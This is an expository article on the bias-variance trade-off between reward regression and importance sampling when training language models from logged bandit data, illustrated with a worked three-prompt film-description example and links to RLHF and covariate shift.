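# The bias-variance trade-off between reward regression and importance sampling in off-policy training of language models

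## What is being estimated when a language model learns from logs?

Off-policy learning means training one decision-making system on data that another produced. For language models, the data often come from a live service that shows people text and records their reactions. Its operators later want to train a better model on these records without experimenting on users. Each small training step requires an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise the average reaction. But the records cover only the texts that the old system served. An analyst can predict the missing reactions with a regression model, which risks systematic error (bias), or reweight the recorded reactions to represent what the new system would have served, which risks a very noisy estimate (variance).

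### A log of film descriptions

Suppose a film service writes a short description of a film for each visitor. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies this case with a simulator in place of real visitors. A small model picks a prompt, here a keyword from a list of 1,000, and a separate language model, whose weights stay fixed, writes one description with that keyword in its instructions. The visitor reads the description and either clicks or does not, and the service stores one row in its log.

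The visitor and the film together make up the context, $x$. The prompt is the action, $a$. The reward, $r$, is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in a given context. The policy that ran while the service collected the log is the logging policy, $\pi_0(a\mid x)$. The policy in training is the target policy, $\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. A log of $n$ visits is the set

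$$\mathcal D=\{(x_i,\,a_i,\,s_i,\,r_i,\,\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i))\}_{i=1}^{n},$$

in which $s_i$ is the description that the visitor saw and the last entry is the probability with which the service made its choice. Not every log has that last entry. Researchers call such records logged bandit feedback, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit": a gambler learns the payout of the arm he pulled and of no other.

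The quantity to maximise is the expected reward,

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x\sim p(x)}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a)\Big],\qquad q(x,a)=\mathbb E[r\mid x,a].$$

Here $p(x)$ is the distribution of contexts, and $q(x,a)$ is the click rate of prompt $a$ in context $x$, averaged over the randomness in the language model's output and in visitors' responses. For the film service, $V(\pi)$ is the overall click rate under policy $\pi$.

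### The policy gradient

In the formula for $V$, only the probabilities $\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ depend on $\theta$. The mix of visitors and their liking for the output of a given prompt stay the same when the parameters move. Differentiating therefore gives

$$\nabla_\theta V(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\sum_a q(x,a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\Big].$$

The sum is awkward to estimate from samples, because the derivatives $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$ are not probabilities: some are negative, and over all actions they add up to zero. The log-derivative trick turns the sum back into an average. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$, so $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Substituting this yields the policy gradient theorem for a single decision:

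$$\nabla_\theta V(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb E_{x\sim p(x),\;a\sim\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}\big[\,q(x,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,\big].$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ is the score function. It points in the direction that makes action $a$ more probable, and the formula weights each direction by the reward the action earns. Moving the derivative inside the average needs justification when actions are continuous. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) lists the conditions, mainly that the probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters, and notes that machine-learning models usually meet them. With a finite list of prompts, the step is ordinary differentiation of a sum.

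The score function averages to zero under its own policy, since $\sum_a\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta=\nabla_\theta 1=0$. Subtracting the same number from every reward (a baseline) therefore leaves the gradient unchanged, and only differences between actions matter. A simple case makes this visible. Take one context and a softmax policy, which has one adjustable score $\theta_k$ for each prompt $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. The theorem then reduces to

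$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_k}=\pi_\theta(k)\,\big(q(k)-V\big).$$

If a prompt's click rate is above the policy's current average, its score should rise in proportion to how often the policy uses that prompt.

If the service could show visitors prompts drawn from $\pi_\theta$, it could estimate the gradient of expected reward by observing the clicks and averaging $r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$. But the logged prompts come from $\pi_0$, so the same average over the log converges to a sum weighted by $\pi_0$ instead of $\pi_\theta$. In general, that sum is not the gradient of expected reward under $\pi_\theta$.

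### Why most of the rewards are missing

Each visit has 1,000 possible rewards, one for each prompt that could have been used, and the log records only the reward for the prompt that was used. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem in advertising, news pages and medicine. A doctor, for example, learns how a patient fared on the treatment given, but not how the patient would have fared on another.

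Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) explain in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* that supervised learning has no such gap, because the data contain the correct answer and a known loss function can score any prediction a new model makes. They say a bandit log over-represents the predictions the old system favoured and has no feedback on those it did not make.

Much of the training of reasoning models also avoids this problem. *RL in Name Only* (2025) describes how the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made a verifier part of the training environment. The model writes a new answer to a mathematics question, and a program checks it and returns the reward immediately. The reward for any answer can therefore be obtained when needed, using some computing time.

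According to *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), an analyst can replay old data through a new system only if they know every causal link between the part that changed and the outcome they measure. This condition holds when an automatic checker scores the outputs, but not when a human reader does. The film service meets it only in part. Its operators can rerun the language model with any of the 999 other prompts and read the descriptions that would have appeared, but they cannot find out how the visitor would have responded. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) bases an evaluation method on this split, with a simulator to regenerate outputs and a small randomised experiment to supply the human scores.

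### Covariate shift, support and logging probabilities

A reward model for the film service takes a context and a prompt and predicts the click rate. The logged pairs follow $p(x)\pi_0(a\mid x)$, but the gradient depends on pairs that follow $p(x)\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$. If the relation between input and reward is the same in both, this difference is a covariate shift. A model can fit the log well on average even if the log contains almost no examples of the prompts that the target policy prefers. Training tends to make the shift worse because every successful step moves $\pi_\theta$ further from $\pi_0$.

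The support of a policy is the set of actions to which it gives positive probability. Following the definition of Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, the logging policy has full support for the target policy if

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid x)>0\;\Longrightarrow\;\pi_0(a\mid x)>0$$

for every context and action. Otherwise support is deficient, and the log has blind spots that more data of the same kind will never fill. Reweighting then treats the missing actions as if they earned a reward of zero. Sachdeva and colleagues illustrate the damage with rewards between −1 and 0. A good policy has a true value of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7, but the bad policy spends 60 per cent of its choices on actions that the logging policy never took. If those actions really earn −1, leaving them out lifts the bad policy's apparent value by 0.6, to −0.1, and an unlimited log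 cannot separate the two. A softmax policy gives every action at least a little probability, so a log that is to serve it without blind spots must come from a system that occasionally tries everything.

Importance sampling is difficult when there are many possible actions, as *POTEC* (Saito, Yao and Joachims, 2023) explains. Actions with zero probability under the logging policy cause bias, but a logging policy that spreads its probability over thousands of actions gives each one so little that reweighting becomes extremely noisy.

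Reweighting also requires the logging probabilities. Dudík and colleagues call it "perfect logging" when a system records the probability of each action as it chooses it. An operator can do this if the system chooses at random with known probabilities. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes how some operators add random noise to the scores that rank the options, some serve a random slice of traffic, and some already run a rule with a random component, from which an analyst can work out the probabilities afterwards. Randomization can have little effect on the service. In an experiment on the search engine Bing, Bottou and colleagues randomly varied the threshold for prominent advertisements over 22 million result pages. The number of prominent advertisements rose slightly, and the differences in clicks and revenue were not statistically significant.

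### Confounding

Unlike covariate shift, confounding distorts the relation between action and reward. A confounder is an unrecorded factor that affects both the choice of text and the response to it. As a result, a prompt's average reward in the log differs from the average it would receive if the service assigned it to everyone.

Bottou and colleagues explain the effect with a medical comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, each given to 350 patients. Open surgery succeeded in 78 per cent of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83 per cent. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93 against 87 per cent) and large ones (73 against 69 per cent). The less invasive procedure had a higher overall success rate because doctors had mostly used it for small stones, which were easier to treat. Applying each treatment's success rates by stone size to all 700 patients gives about 83 per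 cent for surgery and 78 for the other treatment. This correction is possible only because the stone sizes were recorded.

The same error can arise in text logs whenever users influence what they see. Jin and Syrgkanis describe a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it, and then rates its summaries highly. The ratings reflect the reader's taste as well as the model's quality. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, give a more harmful example. People who use hate speech are more likely to read hateful posts and to rate them highly, so a model trained on the raw ratings may fail to unlearn hate speech as intended.

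Random assignment removes confounding because it does not depend on the reader's traits, recorded or not. Lin and colleagues therefore rely on crowdsourced annotation, in which the platform assigns texts to readers at random.

A service that chooses prompts by its own randomised rule is in a similarly good position. But if the rule used the visitor's viewing history and the operators did not save it, a regression on the logged variables is confounded. Reweighting is still valid if the log contains the probability computed at the time of the choice, because that probability already reflects the history.

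### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Let $g=\nabla_\theta V(\pi_\theta)$ be the true gradient and $\hat g$ an estimate of it from a log of $n$ rows. Another log of the same size, from the same service, would give a different $\hat g$. The expectations below run over all such logs:

$$\text{bias}=\mathbb E[\hat g]-g,\qquad \text{variance}=\mathbb E\,\lVert\hat g-\mathbb E[\hat g]\rVert^2,\qquad \text{MSE}=\mathbb E\,\lVert\hat g-g\rVert^2.$$

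Because $g$ is a vector with one entry per parameter, the variance here is the sum of the variances of the entries. Writing $\hat g-g$ as $(\hat g-\mathbb E[\hat g])+(\mathbb E[\hat g]-g)$ and squaring produces a cross term, which vanishes because the first bracket averages to zero. What remains is

$$\text{MSE}=\lVert\text{bias}\rVert^2+\text{variance}.$$

When $\hat g$ is an average over $n$ independent rows, its variance falls in proportion to $1/n$, but more rows do not reduce bias from blind spots or a badly specified reward model. Suppose one row contributes a variance of 100 to an unbiased estimate, and another estimate has a squared bias of 0.01 and negligible variance. The biased estimate is more accurate only when the log has fewer than 10,000 rows.

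Mohamed and colleagues point out that, in training, unbiased gradients come with convergence guarantees and low variance permits larger steps. Those guarantees assume fresh samples at each step, so that the noise averages out. With a fixed log, every step reuses the same rows, so an unrepresentative click pushes the parameters the same way repeatedly, much as a bias would. Mean squared error also ignores the direction of an error. An estimate that is always half the true gradient has a large bias but still points the right way, whereas an error of equal size at right angles to the gradient turns the update away from it.

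### Prompt, response or token

The notation above does not specify what counts as an action. In the film service, an action is one of 1,000 prompts for a frozen model. Kiyohara and colleagues favour this choice because it leaves the language model's safety training untouched, needs only a small policy, and works with models that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface. However, the policy can never produce a text that none of the listed prompts would elicit.

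When we train the language model itself, the action is the whole response. *SeeUPO* (2026) notes that a single-turn exchange is then a contextual bandit, the one-step problem described so far, with the user's request as context. A vocabulary of $|\mathcal V|$ tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds text) allows $|\mathcal V|^{H}$ responses of length $H$, which is about $10^{470}$ for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a response of 100 tokens. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists the number of actions as infinite. A log can contain only a tiny fraction of these responses, and hardly any will appear in it twice.

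The third choice is the single token. Each decision then has only $|\mathcal V|$ options, with the request and all earlier tokens as context. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) describes the saving as a fall from $|\mathcal V|^{l}$ to $|\mathcal V|\times l$ for a sequence of length $l$. But a reader still clicks once, on the finished text, and somebody must decide how much of that reward each token deserves. The saving is also smaller than it looks. A language model's probability for a response $y$ is the product of its token probabilities, so

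$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If every token receives the full reward of the finished text, the token-level gradient is identical to the response-level gradient. *RL in Name Only* similarly argues that token-by-token training with one reward at the end reduces to the bandit problem. Splitting the response into tokens makes each decision smaller but doesn't reduce the number of texts with unobserved rewards.

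## Where do the bias of regression and the variance of importance sampling come from?

Computing the policy gradient requires prompts drawn from the target policy and their true click rates, and a log contains neither. The regression estimator averages over prompts from the target policy but uses predicted click rates. The importance-sampling estimator uses the recorded clicks but reweights them.

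Let $\psi_\theta(x,a)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ stand for the score function, and let $\hat q(x,a)$ be the click rate that a reward model predicts. The regression estimator is

$$\hat g_{\text{reg}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid x_i)\,\psi_\theta(x_i,a)\,\hat q(x_i,a).$$

The recorded clicks enter this formula only through $\hat q$. Dudík and colleagues call this approach the direct method. With 1,000 prompts, a computer can evaluate the inner sum exactly, but when the action is a whole response, it has to estimate the sum by averaging over responses sampled from $\pi_\theta$.

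The importance-sampling estimator is

$$\hat g_{\text{IS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\psi_\theta(x_i,a_i)\,r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}.$$

The importance weight $w_i$ is the probability that the target policy chooses the logged prompt, divided by the probability that the logging policy chooses it. If the target policy is twice as likely to choose a prompt, each logged row with that prompt counts double.

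### An example with three prompts

Suppose the film service has one kind of visitor, one film and three prompts, A, B and C. The old system nearly always used A. The target is a softmax policy with three adjustable parameters (logits), and it now puts most of its probability on C, the best prompt.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging probability | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Target probability | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
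| True click rate | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Importance weight | 0.22 | 2.22 | 60 |
| Score with respect to C's logit | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| True gradient for the prompt's own logit | −0.052 | −0.032 | 0.084 |

The target policy's click rate is $V=0.2(0.5)+0.2(0.6)+0.6(0.9)=0.76$. The last row follows from the softmax formula $\pi_\theta(k)(q(k)-V)$, which for C gives $0.6\times(0.9-0.76)=0.084$. A correct training step therefore makes C even more common and A and B less common.

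### The bias of regression

Take a reward model that does not depend on the log in hand, because its developers fitted it to other data. Averaging $\hat g_{\text{reg}}$ over all possible logs and subtracting the true gradient leaves

$$\text{bias}(\hat g_{\text{reg}})=\mathbb E_{x\sim p(x),\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\psi_\theta(x,a)\,\big(\hat q(x,a)-q(x,a)\big)\big].$$

The score function averages to zero under $\pi_\theta$, so an error that is the same for all prompts in a context does not bias the gradient. For the softmax policy, the bias in the gradient with respect to logit $k$ is $\pi_\theta(k)(\Delta(k)-\bar\Delta)$, where $\Delta(k)=\hat q(k)-q(k)$ is the error for prompt $k$ and $\bar\Delta$ is the average error under $\pi_\theta$.

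A reward model that predicts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for A, B and C is 0.4 too low for each, but it still yields exactly the right gradient. A second model is correct on A and B but predicts 0.5 for C. It puts the policy's click rate at 0.52 and the gradient for C at $0.6\times(0.5-0.52)=-0.012$, a bias of −0.096. The gradient has the wrong sign, so training would make C, the best prompt, less likely. Any prediction for C above 0.55, the average of its predictions for A and B, would have given the right sign.

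Choosing between the models by their error on the log would select the wrong one. The model that is 0.4 too low everywhere has a mean squared error of 0.16 on logged rows, while the one that fails only on C has an error of 0.0016, because C appears in one row in a hundred. Covariate shift can have this effect whenever analysts fit the reward model without reference to the target policy, and Dudík and colleagues describe fitting it this way as typical.

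If the model ranks the prompts correctly, the gradient has the right sign for the best and worst prompts, because the prompt with the highest predicted rate always gets a positive gradient and the one with the lowest a negative gradient. For prompts in between, the sign depends on whether the prediction is above the policy's predicted average, so it can be wrong even when the ranking is right. For example, predictions of 0.1, 0.85 and 0.9 rank all three prompts correctly but give a predicted average of 0.73. B's prediction of 0.85 is above that average, so the gradient raises B's probability when it should lower it.

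The same substitution is common in multi-step reinforcement learning, where actor-critic methods replace the true long-run reward in the policy gradient with a learned function called the critic. Fan and Ramadge (2021), in *Explaining Off-Policy Actor-Critic From A Bias-Variance Perspective*, bound the critic's error by the sum of three terms: its fitting error on stored data, a term for the mismatch between the current policy and the earlier policies that produced the data, and a sampling term. Supervised training of the critic reduces only the fitting error.

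With a fixed reward model, the regression estimator has very little variance, because only the contexts in the log can vary. The three-prompt example has just one context, so the estimate is −0.012 for a log of any size. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) derive the matching result for estimates of a policy's value in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*. They show that the variance of the direct method has no term for the randomness of rewards or for the logging policy. They too assume that the reward model comes from separate data. If the analyst fits it to the same log, noise in the clicks affects the estimate through the fitted model.

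### Why importance sampling is unbiased

The proof takes one substitution. In each row the logging policy chose the prompt, so the expected contribution of a row is

$$\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid x)>0}\pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\psi_\theta(x,a)\,q(x,a)\Big]
=\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid x)>0}\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,\psi_\theta(x,a)\,q(x,a)\Big].$$

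The logging probabilities cancel. Under full support, the remaining sum covers every prompt that the target policy uses, so it equals the true gradient. This holds however the click rates depend on context and prompt.

If the logging policy never chose C, only the terms for A and B would remain, and the expected gradient for C would be $-0.06-0.072=-0.132$. If it had even a 1 per cent chance of choosing C in each row, the expectation would be correct, but the estimate would depend heavily on the few rows where C appears.

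### The variance of importance sampling

For independent rows, the variance is the mean square of one row's contribution, less the square of its mean, divided by $n$:

$$\text{Var}(\hat g_{\text{IS}})=\frac1n\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[w^2r^2\lVert\psi_\theta\rVert^2\big]-\lVert g\rVert^2\Big).$$

A click is 0 or 1, so $r^2=r$, and prompt $a$ contributes $\frac{\pi_\theta(a)^2}{\pi_0(a)}\,\psi_\theta(a)^2\,q(a)$ to the expectation. For C's logit, A contributes 0.008, B 0.096 and C 5.184. The total is 5.288, and 98 per cent of it comes from rows with C, which make up 1 per cent of the log. Subtracting $0.084^2=0.007$ leaves a variance of 5.28 per row. With 1,000 rows, the standard error is $\sqrt{5.28/1000}=0.073$, nearly as large as the gradient of 0.084.

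The weight enters as a square. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the length of the score vector never exceeds $G$, the variance is at most $G^2\,\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[w^2]/n$. The mean squared weight in this bound is

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[w^2]=\sum_a\frac{\pi_\theta(a)^2}{\pi_0(a)}=\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}[w],$$

which is 36.49 in the example. The last form is the average weight that the target policy's own choices would receive. It is large when the target policy prefers what the logging policy avoided. Dudík, Langford and Li isolate this effect for the value of a policy that always takes one action. If the logging policy took that action with probability $p$, their variance formula contains the squared reward multiplied by $(1-p)/p$. For an action logged once in a hundred times, that factor is 99.

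With a finite list of prompts and full support, the variance is finite. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can have infinite variance in other settings, for instance when both policies draw a number from normal distributions with the same mean and the target's variance is at least twice the logging policy's. Even with two normal distributions of equal variance, the mean squared weight is $e^9$, about 8,100, if their means are three standard deviations apart. The weight of a long text is a product over its tokens and can be even more extreme.

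Most of the variance comes from how many times each prompt happens to appear in the log, rather than from noisy clicks. Lin and colleagues split the variance of value estimates into a part due to the randomness of readers' responses and a part that would remain if every response were certain. Applying the same split to C's logit gives 0.56 for the clicks and 4.72 for the rest. In a log of 1,000 rows, C appears ten times on average but might appear five or fifteen times, and each clicked C raises the estimate by $60\times0.4/1000=0.024$.

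A simple regression avoids this larger part. Suppose a log contains 900 rows with A, 90 with B and 10 with C, and the analyst uses each prompt's observed click rate as $\hat q$. The gradient for C is then unbiased, with a standard error of 0.024, about a third of importance sampling's, because an average does not depend on how many rows went into it.

The answer has to do with contexts. The table of averages works because every visitor is the same, so ten rows all inform the same click rate. Wang, in *Off-policy Learning in Theory and in the Wild*, presents a theorem for the opposite case, in which contexts vary continuously and no visitor appears twice. Suppose that nothing is known about the click rates except upper limits on their size and noise. Then for a large enough log, the worst-case mean squared error of any estimator of a policy's value is at least a constant times

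$$\frac1n\,\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[w^2(\sigma^2+R_{\max}^2)\big],$$

where $\sigma^2$ limits the variance of a single reward and $R_{\max}$ limits its mean. Importance sampling achieves this rate, so in the worst case its large variance is unavoidable. Regression can do better when similar visitors or similar prompts really do have similar click rates, and when the model captures the pattern. Wang's slides describe real data as seldom pathological enough for the worst case, but they also say that reward models in practice are never exactly right.

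### Effective sample size

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, define the effective sample size of a weighted sample as the number of draws from the target distribution that would give an equally accurate estimate. In terms of variances, it is $n$ times the variance of an estimate from $n$ direct draws, divided by the variance of the weighted estimate. Neither variance is usually known, so practitioners use an approximation that goes back to a 1992 report by Augustine Kong:

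$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\text{Var}_{\pi_0}(w)}=\frac{n}{\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[w^2]}\approx\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The two exact forms agree because the weights average to 1 under the logging policy. To derive the formula, let $h$ be the quantity to average and $\mu$ its mean under the target policy. If the analyst divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, the variance of the weighted average is roughly $\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[w^2(h-\mu)^2]/n$, which equals $\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}[w(h-\mu)^2]/n$. If $h$ is unrelated to the weights, this factors into $\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}[w]\,\text{Var}_{\pi_\theta}(h)/n$. Averaging $n_{\text{eff}}$ direct draws from the target policy would give a variance of $\text{Var}_{\pi_\theta}(h)/n_{\text{eff}}$, and equating the two gives $n_{\text{eff}} = n/\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}[w]$.

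By this measure, the 1,000 rows in the example are worth $1000/36.49$, or about 27 direct observations of the target policy. But the measure assumes that $h$ is unrelated to the weights, which is rarely true, and Elvira and colleagues object that the same weights can work well for one function and very badly for another. In the example, exact variances for the plain importance-sampling estimator give an effective sample size of 30 for C's logit, 67 for A's, 69 for B's, and less than 6 for the policy's value.

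The effective sample size computed from observed weights has a more dangerous flaw. It always lies between 1 and $n$, so it cannot show that the variance is infinite, and it contains no information about actions missing from the sample. In a log of only 100 rows, there is a 37 per cent chance that C, the most important prompt, never appears, and the measure is highest when that happens. With 91 rows of A and 9 of B, for example, the observed weights give an effective sample size of 33, while the true probabilities give 2.7.

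### How a gradient's variance differs from a value's

An estimate of the policy's value averages $w\,r$, and an estimate of its gradient averages $w\,r\,\psi_\theta$. For C's logit, the score $\psi_\theta$ is at most 0.6 in absolute value, which lowers the variance per row from 32.1 for the value to 5.28 for the gradient. But the gradient is also much smaller than the value, because it depends only on differences between click rates. The table compares errors for 1,000 rows, first with the target policy equal to the logging policy, as at the start of training, and then with the example's target policy.

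| Target policy | Quantity | True value | Standard error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as logging | Value | 0.513 | 0.016 | 3% |
| Same as logging | Gradient for C | 0.0039 | 0.0030 | 77% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | Value | 0.76 | 0.179 | 24% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | Gradient for C | 0.084 | 0.073 | 87% |

A log can be good enough to evaluate a policy but too small to improve it. At the start, all weights equal 1 and the effective sample size is the full 1,000, which is enough to estimate the value to within a few per cent. But only about ten rows contain C, too few to tell much about whether it should be used more.

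The gradient's variance, summed over the three logits, is 8.07 per row. Subtracting a baseline from every reward changes this variance but not the true gradient.

### Which error is larger?

For the reward model that predicts 0.5 for C, the mean squared error of the regression estimate is the squared bias, $0.096^2=0.0092$, whatever the size of the log. For importance sampling it is $5.28/n$. The two are equal at

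$$n=\frac{5.281}{0.009216}\approx573.$$

Regression has the lower mean squared error below about 573 rows, and importance sampling does above that. Counting all three logits moves the crossover only to about 583. The quality of the reward model has a much larger effect, because mean squared error includes the square of the bias. If the model predicted 0.8 for C, its error would be a quarter as large, and importance sampling would need about 9,200 rows to match regression.

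Mean squared error is a poor guide to training here. With 100 rows, importance sampling has nearly six times the mean squared error of regression. But regression's estimate for C has the wrong sign in every log of that size, while importance sampling's has the wrong sign in about 40 per cent, mostly those with no clicked C. With 1,000 rows, importance sampling gets the sign wrong in about 12 per cent of logs. A service that retrains repeatedly on new logs would eventually move towards C if it used importance sampling and away from C if it used regression.

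Dudík, Langford and Li measured bias and variance on nine public classification datasets. They turned each dataset into a bandit problem by revealing the loss for one randomly chosen label per example, and then estimated a classifier's error rate 500 times. Importance sampling was unbiased, as the theory predicts. The direct method, with a linear model of the loss, had a much larger bias and did so badly that they left it out of their training comparison. However, the design favoured importance sampling, because labels were chosen uniformly at random and the datasets had between 4 and 26 classes, so no weight could exceed 26.

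### From survey weights to policy training

Both estimators predate their use in machine learning. Dudík, Langford and Li explain them using the example of a survey that some people do not answer. A statistician can weight each reply by the inverse of the probability that such a person would reply, or fit a regression that predicts opinions from age, sex and income and apply it to everybody. Dudík and colleagues trace the weighting approach to a 1952 paper by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson. This approach is called inverse propensity scoring, where the propensity is the probability of the recorded choice. Kiyohara and colleagues credit the gradient version of regression to work by Vijay Konda and John Tsitsiklis in 1999.

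According to Swaminathan and Joachims, earlier researchers had used propensity weights mainly to score a small set of candidate policies and pick the best by exhaustive search. Their 2015 method included the weighted estimate in an objective that gradient descent could optimise over infinitely many policies. They did not use reward regression, citing earlier work that found it generalised poorly.

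Swaminathan and Joachims also recognised that searching for the policy with the highest estimate can select one whose estimate is high only by chance. This can happen because estimates have low variance for policies close to the logging policy but vary widely for policies that favour rarely logged outputs. To reduce this risk, they penalised policies whose estimates had high variance.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback as regression

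In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators judge a collection of responses, usually by choosing the better of two. Developers fit a reward model $\hat q$ to these judgements and, in the standard procedure, freeze it. The language model $\pi_\theta$ then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more probable. This procedure uses the regression estimator, but averages over fresh samples instead of summing over all actions.

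Lin and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the training objective. They consider proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm widely used for RLHF, and omit its clipping rule and its additional loss terms. What remains is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\,\hat q(x,y)\Big]=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat q(x,y)\big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that wrote the sampled responses. The right-hand side is the expected predicted reward, which Lin and colleagues call outcome modelling. Differentiating it gives the regression estimator's expectation.

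The ratio on the left is an importance weight that corrects for the difference between the current model and the model that wrote the latest batch. That model is often the one from the previous step, so the ratio usually stays near 1. The ratio does not reweight the human judgements, which came from an earlier set of responses, so errors that the reward model learned from that set remain in the gradient.

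Drawing fresh samples reduces noise but does not remove this bias. If the film service drew 10,000 prompts from the target policy and scored them with the model that predicts 0.5 for C, it would estimate C's gradient at −0.012 with a standard error of 0.0026. More samples would shrink the standard error without bringing the estimate closer to 0.084.

When a reward model is fitted to comparisons in the usual way, the fit depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same request, so the data leave a constant for each request undetermined. This constant adds no bias because it does not affect the policy gradient. Errors in the score differences do affect the gradient, and a reward model is most likely to make them on responses unlike those the annotators saw.

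Some methods do not use a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the recorded comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Lin and colleagues see a resemblance to importance weighting, since both work on the probabilities of recorded texts, but they leave deriving one from the other to future work.

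## When does a learned reward model mislead the gradient?

A reward model misleads the gradient when its errors differ across the actions the target policy takes, as when the film service's model underrated only prompt C. Such errors arise when the model is too simple or the log is too short, so a longer log fixes only some of them. Training makes them worse by steering the policy towards texts that the model overrates.

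### The best fit in the wrong place

Suppose the film service's reward model predicts the click rate as a straight-line function of the number of superlatives each prompt asks for, which is one for A, two for B and none for C. No straight line passes through the true rates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, so the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters is right for all three prompts. Least squares gives the line with the smallest average squared error on the log, where A makes up 90 per cent of the rows and C only 1 per cent.

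| | Rate for A | Rate for B | Rate for C | Gradient for C | Squared error on the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.084 | 0 |
| Unweighted fit | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.47 | −0.015 | 0.0022 |
| Weighted fit | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.065 | 0.0324 |

Both fits assume an unlimited log, and the last column leaves out the noise in the clicks. The unweighted line slopes upwards to match A and B, and predicts so low a reward for C that the gradient has the wrong sign. Another million rows in the same proportions would give the same line. Multiplying each row's squared error by its importance weight produces the line that an unlimited log from the target policy would give. That line slopes downwards and puts A and B in the wrong order, but all three logits get a gradient with the right sign.

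Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, derived this weighting from the importance-sampling identity. He also showed that if the model is correctly specified, ordinary unweighted fitting is best for large samples. For moderate samples, the best weights lie between uniform weights and full importance weights. One compromise, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to Shimodaira, is to raise each weight to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting).

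### Too few data

A model with a separate click rate for each prompt can represent the truth, so with an unlimited log it gives the right gradient without any weighting. On a short log it can still fail, because C may appear once or not at all. More data do help in this case, though slowly. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, show that the excess error of a well-specified model on the target distribution shrinks in proportion to

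$$\frac{\text{Tr}\big(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}\big)}{n}.$$

The Fisher information matrices $\mathcal I_S$ and $\mathcal I_T$ measure how much information about the parameters is in a row from the log and a row from the target distribution, respectively. For the model with one rate per prompt, the trace is the sum of the three importance weights, 62.4. It would be 3 if the log came from the target policy, so the service needs a log about 21 times as long for the same accuracy. Ge and colleagues prove that no other method can beat unweighted maximum likelihood here by more than a constant factor. For some misspecified models, they find that weighted fitting is optimal in the worst case.

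Researchers disagree about whether large neural networks are well specified. Ge and colleagues consider them expressive enough to be approximately so, but *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) argues that over-parameterised models can be misspecified too. An analyst can check for misspecification by refitting the model on growing portions of the log and measuring its error on rare actions in held-out rows. If the error levels off well above the noise in the rewards, the cause is misspecification rather than too little data.

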